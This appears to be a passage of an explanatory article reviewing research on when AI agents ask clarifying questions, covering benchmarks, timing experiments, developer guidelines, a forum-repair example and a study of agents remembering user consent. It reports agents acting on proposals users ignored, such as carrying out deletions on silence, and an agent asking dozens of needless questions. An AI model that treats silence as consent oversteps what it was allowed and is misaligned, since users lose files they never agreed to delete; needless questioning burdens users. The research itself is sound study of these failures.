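Agents often guess at details that a programmer would recognise as undecided. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a user asked for code to "organize" a list. A GPT-5 agent asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. CodeLlama-70B, an older model, sorted the list by ascending ID number without asking.

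In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 500 real reports of software problems. They had GPT-4o shorten each report, removing details such as error messages, and gave the full version to a simulated user who could answer the agents' questions. None of the models asked questions without an explicit prompt. When the researchers required them to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. The simulated user could also tell agents which files to change, so part of the benefit came from help that many real users couldn't give.

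Those models are now old, but newer ones still depend heavily on getting answers. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from software jobs on the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request and could ask a simulated client any number of questions before writing code. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed every test on 67 tasks.

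The researchers gave two cheaper models the same tasks under different conditions. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the software passed every test.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6 | 5 |
| Questions at any time during the work | 26 | 13 |
| Questions only before coding | 49 | 39 |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75 | 71 |

The success rates without questions make guessing look worse than it often is. The tests required the software to accept particular inputs and produce particular outputs, so a useful program could fail because it used a different format. A real client might accept that program or ask for a small change.

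The gap between the two middle rows is more surprising, because agents that could ask at any time could also have asked everything at the beginning. Li and colleagues suggest that new answers kept changing the agents' plans, and that the agents confused old assumptions with current requirements. The agents may instead have put off questions once they could start coding, then never asked some of them. The agents that could ask at any time also did worse when the researchers quizzed them on the requirements, which fits both explanations.

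Even the agents that asked first ended the conversation too soon, when the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. Agents also didn't always understand what they were told, and gave wrong answers on 3% to 6% of the requirements the client had fully explained.

The simulated client was also more reliable than most people because a second model checked its replies, a safeguard that a human client answering in a hurry doesn't have. The second model sent back 561 of 4,418 replies for revision, and about 300 of those were wrong.

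### When an answer comes too late

An agent might spend 30 steps building a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* to explain why timing matters. They removed one piece of information from each of 84 tasks, then supplied it at different points in the work without waiting for the agent to ask. The missing piece might be the goal or an input, such as which data to use. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts.

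| When the information arrived | Online tools: goal | Online tools: input | Coding: goal | Coding: input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 57 | 83 | 83 |
| 10% of the way through | 78 | 46 | 86 | 100 |
| 30% | 50 | 36 | 81 | 92 |
| 50% | 44 | 36 | 67 | 79 |
| 70% | 39 | 32 | 81 | 79 |
| 90% | 39 | 25 | 71 | 75 |
| Never | 40 | 33 | 46 | 63 |

In the tasks with online tools, learning the goal helped agents a great deal at the beginning but not at all by 70% of the way through. Gulati and colleagues go further in their summary, stating that any clarification in the second half is worse than none. Their coding results contradict this, since agents that learned the goal or input late still did better than agents that never learned it.

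Late answers may do less harm in coding because an agent can rewrite a function and rerun the tests. But some of the coding tasks were so short that all five interruptions came at the first step, which makes late answers look better than they were. The samples were also small, with 18 to 28 combinations of task and model in each column, so differences within a column mean little.

Late answers also waste work. On the coding tasks, agents that got the information early had taken an average of 0.7 steps that fully informed agents didn't take, compared with 10.4 for agents that got it late.

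These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because a late answer can be better than none and still be worse than an early one. Gulati's agents also received exactly the information they lacked, whereas Li's had to work out what to ask.

When models could choose whether and when to ask for clarification, they asked late or not at all. Each model ran 100 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 completed only 3% of its sessions successfully, compared with 11% for Claude, so asking more often didn't guarantee better work.

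Agents can also ask unnecessary questions. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tested an agent that turns written briefs into engineering designs. Letting it ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about briefs that left nothing out. Limiting it to questions about points it had marked as assumptions stopped the needless questions, but the agent lost three correct results because it didn't ask about some assumptions even though it had marked them.

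Separating the search for missing information from the coding may help. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) reports that a system with a separate agent for this search outperformed a single agent, which scored 61.2%. The system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. *CONTRA* (2026), a method that looks widely for possible questions and then filters out unnecessary ones, found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code did with the same underlying model.

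### What developers' guidelines advise

OpenAI's guidelines focus more on the consequences of an action than on the vagueness of a request. The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) says assistants should consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". In a later explanation of its approach, OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. This approach is close to the expected-cost rule, but it doesn't use numbers.

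Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when tasks are ambiguous. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. They think rules make most sense when mistakes are serious enough that people need to be able to predict what Claude will do. By that reasoning, a fixed rule would make more sense for permanent deletion than for choosing a folder name.

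Anthropic also opposes requiring people to approve every action an agent takes, because it thinks this would slow them down without necessarily making them safer. The findings on experienced users support the claim that approvals slow people down, since many of these users turned approvals off.

Advice to ask "as appropriate" is sensible but hard to test, because both an agent that asks in half its sessions and one that never asks could be consistent with it.

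### Four ways to handle one repair

*SWE-Journey* (2026) includes a task that shows how much the timing of a question can matter. The administrator of an online forum finds that attachments display incorrectly and old files can't be cleaned up. The agent has to make the forum store file locations consistently, reconnect attachments to their posts and repair the clean-up. In a test with a simulated administrator who couldn't code, Claude Opus 5 asked a clarifying question and kept the file-location format the forum required. GPT-5.6 Sol started correctly, but vague follow-up messages led it away from the required design.

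Suppose the agent needs 40 minutes for this job and has two doubts. It doesn't know which format for file locations other programs rely on, or which old files are safe to delete. The administrator leaves for a meeting five minutes after sending the request and returns an hour later. With these invented timings, four policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Job finished after | What the administrator has to do | Main risk |
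|---|---|---|---|
| Ask at the start | About 40 minutes | Answer before she leaves | The agent hasn't yet found the real difficulty |
| Ask after 20 minutes and wait | About 85 minutes | Return to the problem after her meeting | The work stands still for 45 minutes |
| Proceed and state assumptions | About 40 minutes | Read the assumptions and check them | She learns of a bad deletion after it has happened |
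| Do the reversible part first | Just over 65 minutes | Check the repair and approve the deletion | The repair uses the wrong format |

Asking at the start is best if the agent already knows what to ask. It should at least look through the code first, since it may find the answer to one question there and think of a better one. If the search takes more than five minutes, the administrator will have gone.

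By the halfway point, the agent can ask a much more specific question, such as whether to delete 300 files that don't belong to any post, 40 of which appear on the home page. While it waits, it could continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, which would remove most of the delay.

When the format for file locations is unclear, an agent can state its assumption and continue, provided it can convert the locations back later. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* counts a response as stating an assumption only if the agent makes it explicit before giving the full answer. This standard is useful for coding agents too, because "I assumed that files without a post were unwanted" is little help in the last line of a long report, especially if the agent has already deleted the files.

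The agent can protect the old files by doing the reversible part first. It repairs the display on a separate copy of the code, lists the files to delete and waits for the administrator to return before deleting them. Like the Minecraft builders who acted first and checked afterwards, it gives her something definite to correct. But she has to understand what she is approving, and she may learn very little from a list of 300 file names. The agent could instead group the files and point out the 40 on the home page.

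This policy would probably cause few interruptions. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, Claude judged that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If these were spread evenly, a job of 200 actions would contain one or two. But a reversible change can still be hard to undo. If forum members upload files in the wrong format for a week, someone will have to convert those files as well.

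For this job, the agent should ask about the format before the administrator leaves if it notices the question in time. If it doesn't, it should follow the format most of the existing code uses and say so at the top of its report. In either case, it should leave the deletion until she returns. None of the experiments described here compared all four policies, so this advice rests on separate findings about early questions, late answers and reversible actions.

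### Remembering what the user agreed to

Suppose the agent ends its report by proposing that every month it delete any files that have no post, and the administrator closes the window without replying. A month later, the agent should ask before deleting anything. If she had accepted the proposal, asking again would waste her time.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested whether agents remember this difference. In their opening example, an assistant proposes to decline future sales pitches. In one version the user accepts, and in the other the user moves on without responding. When another pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second.

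The researchers wrote 160 such scenarios and placed them in simulated histories of 18 conversations spread over several months. An agent got credit for a pair only if it acted on the accepted proposal and asked about the ignored one. An agent that always acted or always asked would score zero, and one that tossed a coin each time would score about 25%.

The researchers tried four small, cheap models with four memory systems, which save selected information from past conversations. No combination scored above 23%. When given the entire history instead, the models scored between 3% and 14%. In most of the errors with the full history, the agent had evidence about whether the user had agreed but failed to act on it.

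Remembering more could even make things worse. When the researchers added the text of the assistant's proposals to one memory system, Qwen3.8-Flash carried out 53% of ignored proposals, up from 26%. Stating whether the user had accepted each proposal helped. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-Flash scored 7% when it had only the proposals and 73% when it also had their status.

Memory systems tend to lose this status because they store facts about the user. "The user wants sales pitches declined" looks the same whether she said so or ignored the assistant's suggestion to decline them. Chen and colleagues also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these agents kept an ignored proposal in memory, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. Unanswered suggestions became instructions without anyone mishearing or misunderstanding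 anything.

Their remedy, Grounding Layer, keeps a separate list of arrangements. Each entry records who proposed the arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which part of the conversation supports the entry. The agent must check the list before any consequential action. With the full history available, Grounding Layer raised DeepSeek's score from 6% to 56% and Qwen's from 13% to 49%. Like Traum's model, it explicitly tracks the status of each item, but that status covers agreement as well as understanding.

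That distinction matters because people often show understanding by carrying on. If the administrator ignores the proposal about monthly deletion and asks a question about the home page, she may have understood the proposal, but she hasn't agreed to it. At other times, carrying on does mean agreement. Chen and colleagues found that users in WildChat gave no response to 24% of assistants' proposals and implicitly accepted 41%, but the agents they tested treated the two alike. An agent will keep asking about things the user thinks she has settled if it needs an explicit "yes", but it may delete her files every month if it takes silence as consent.
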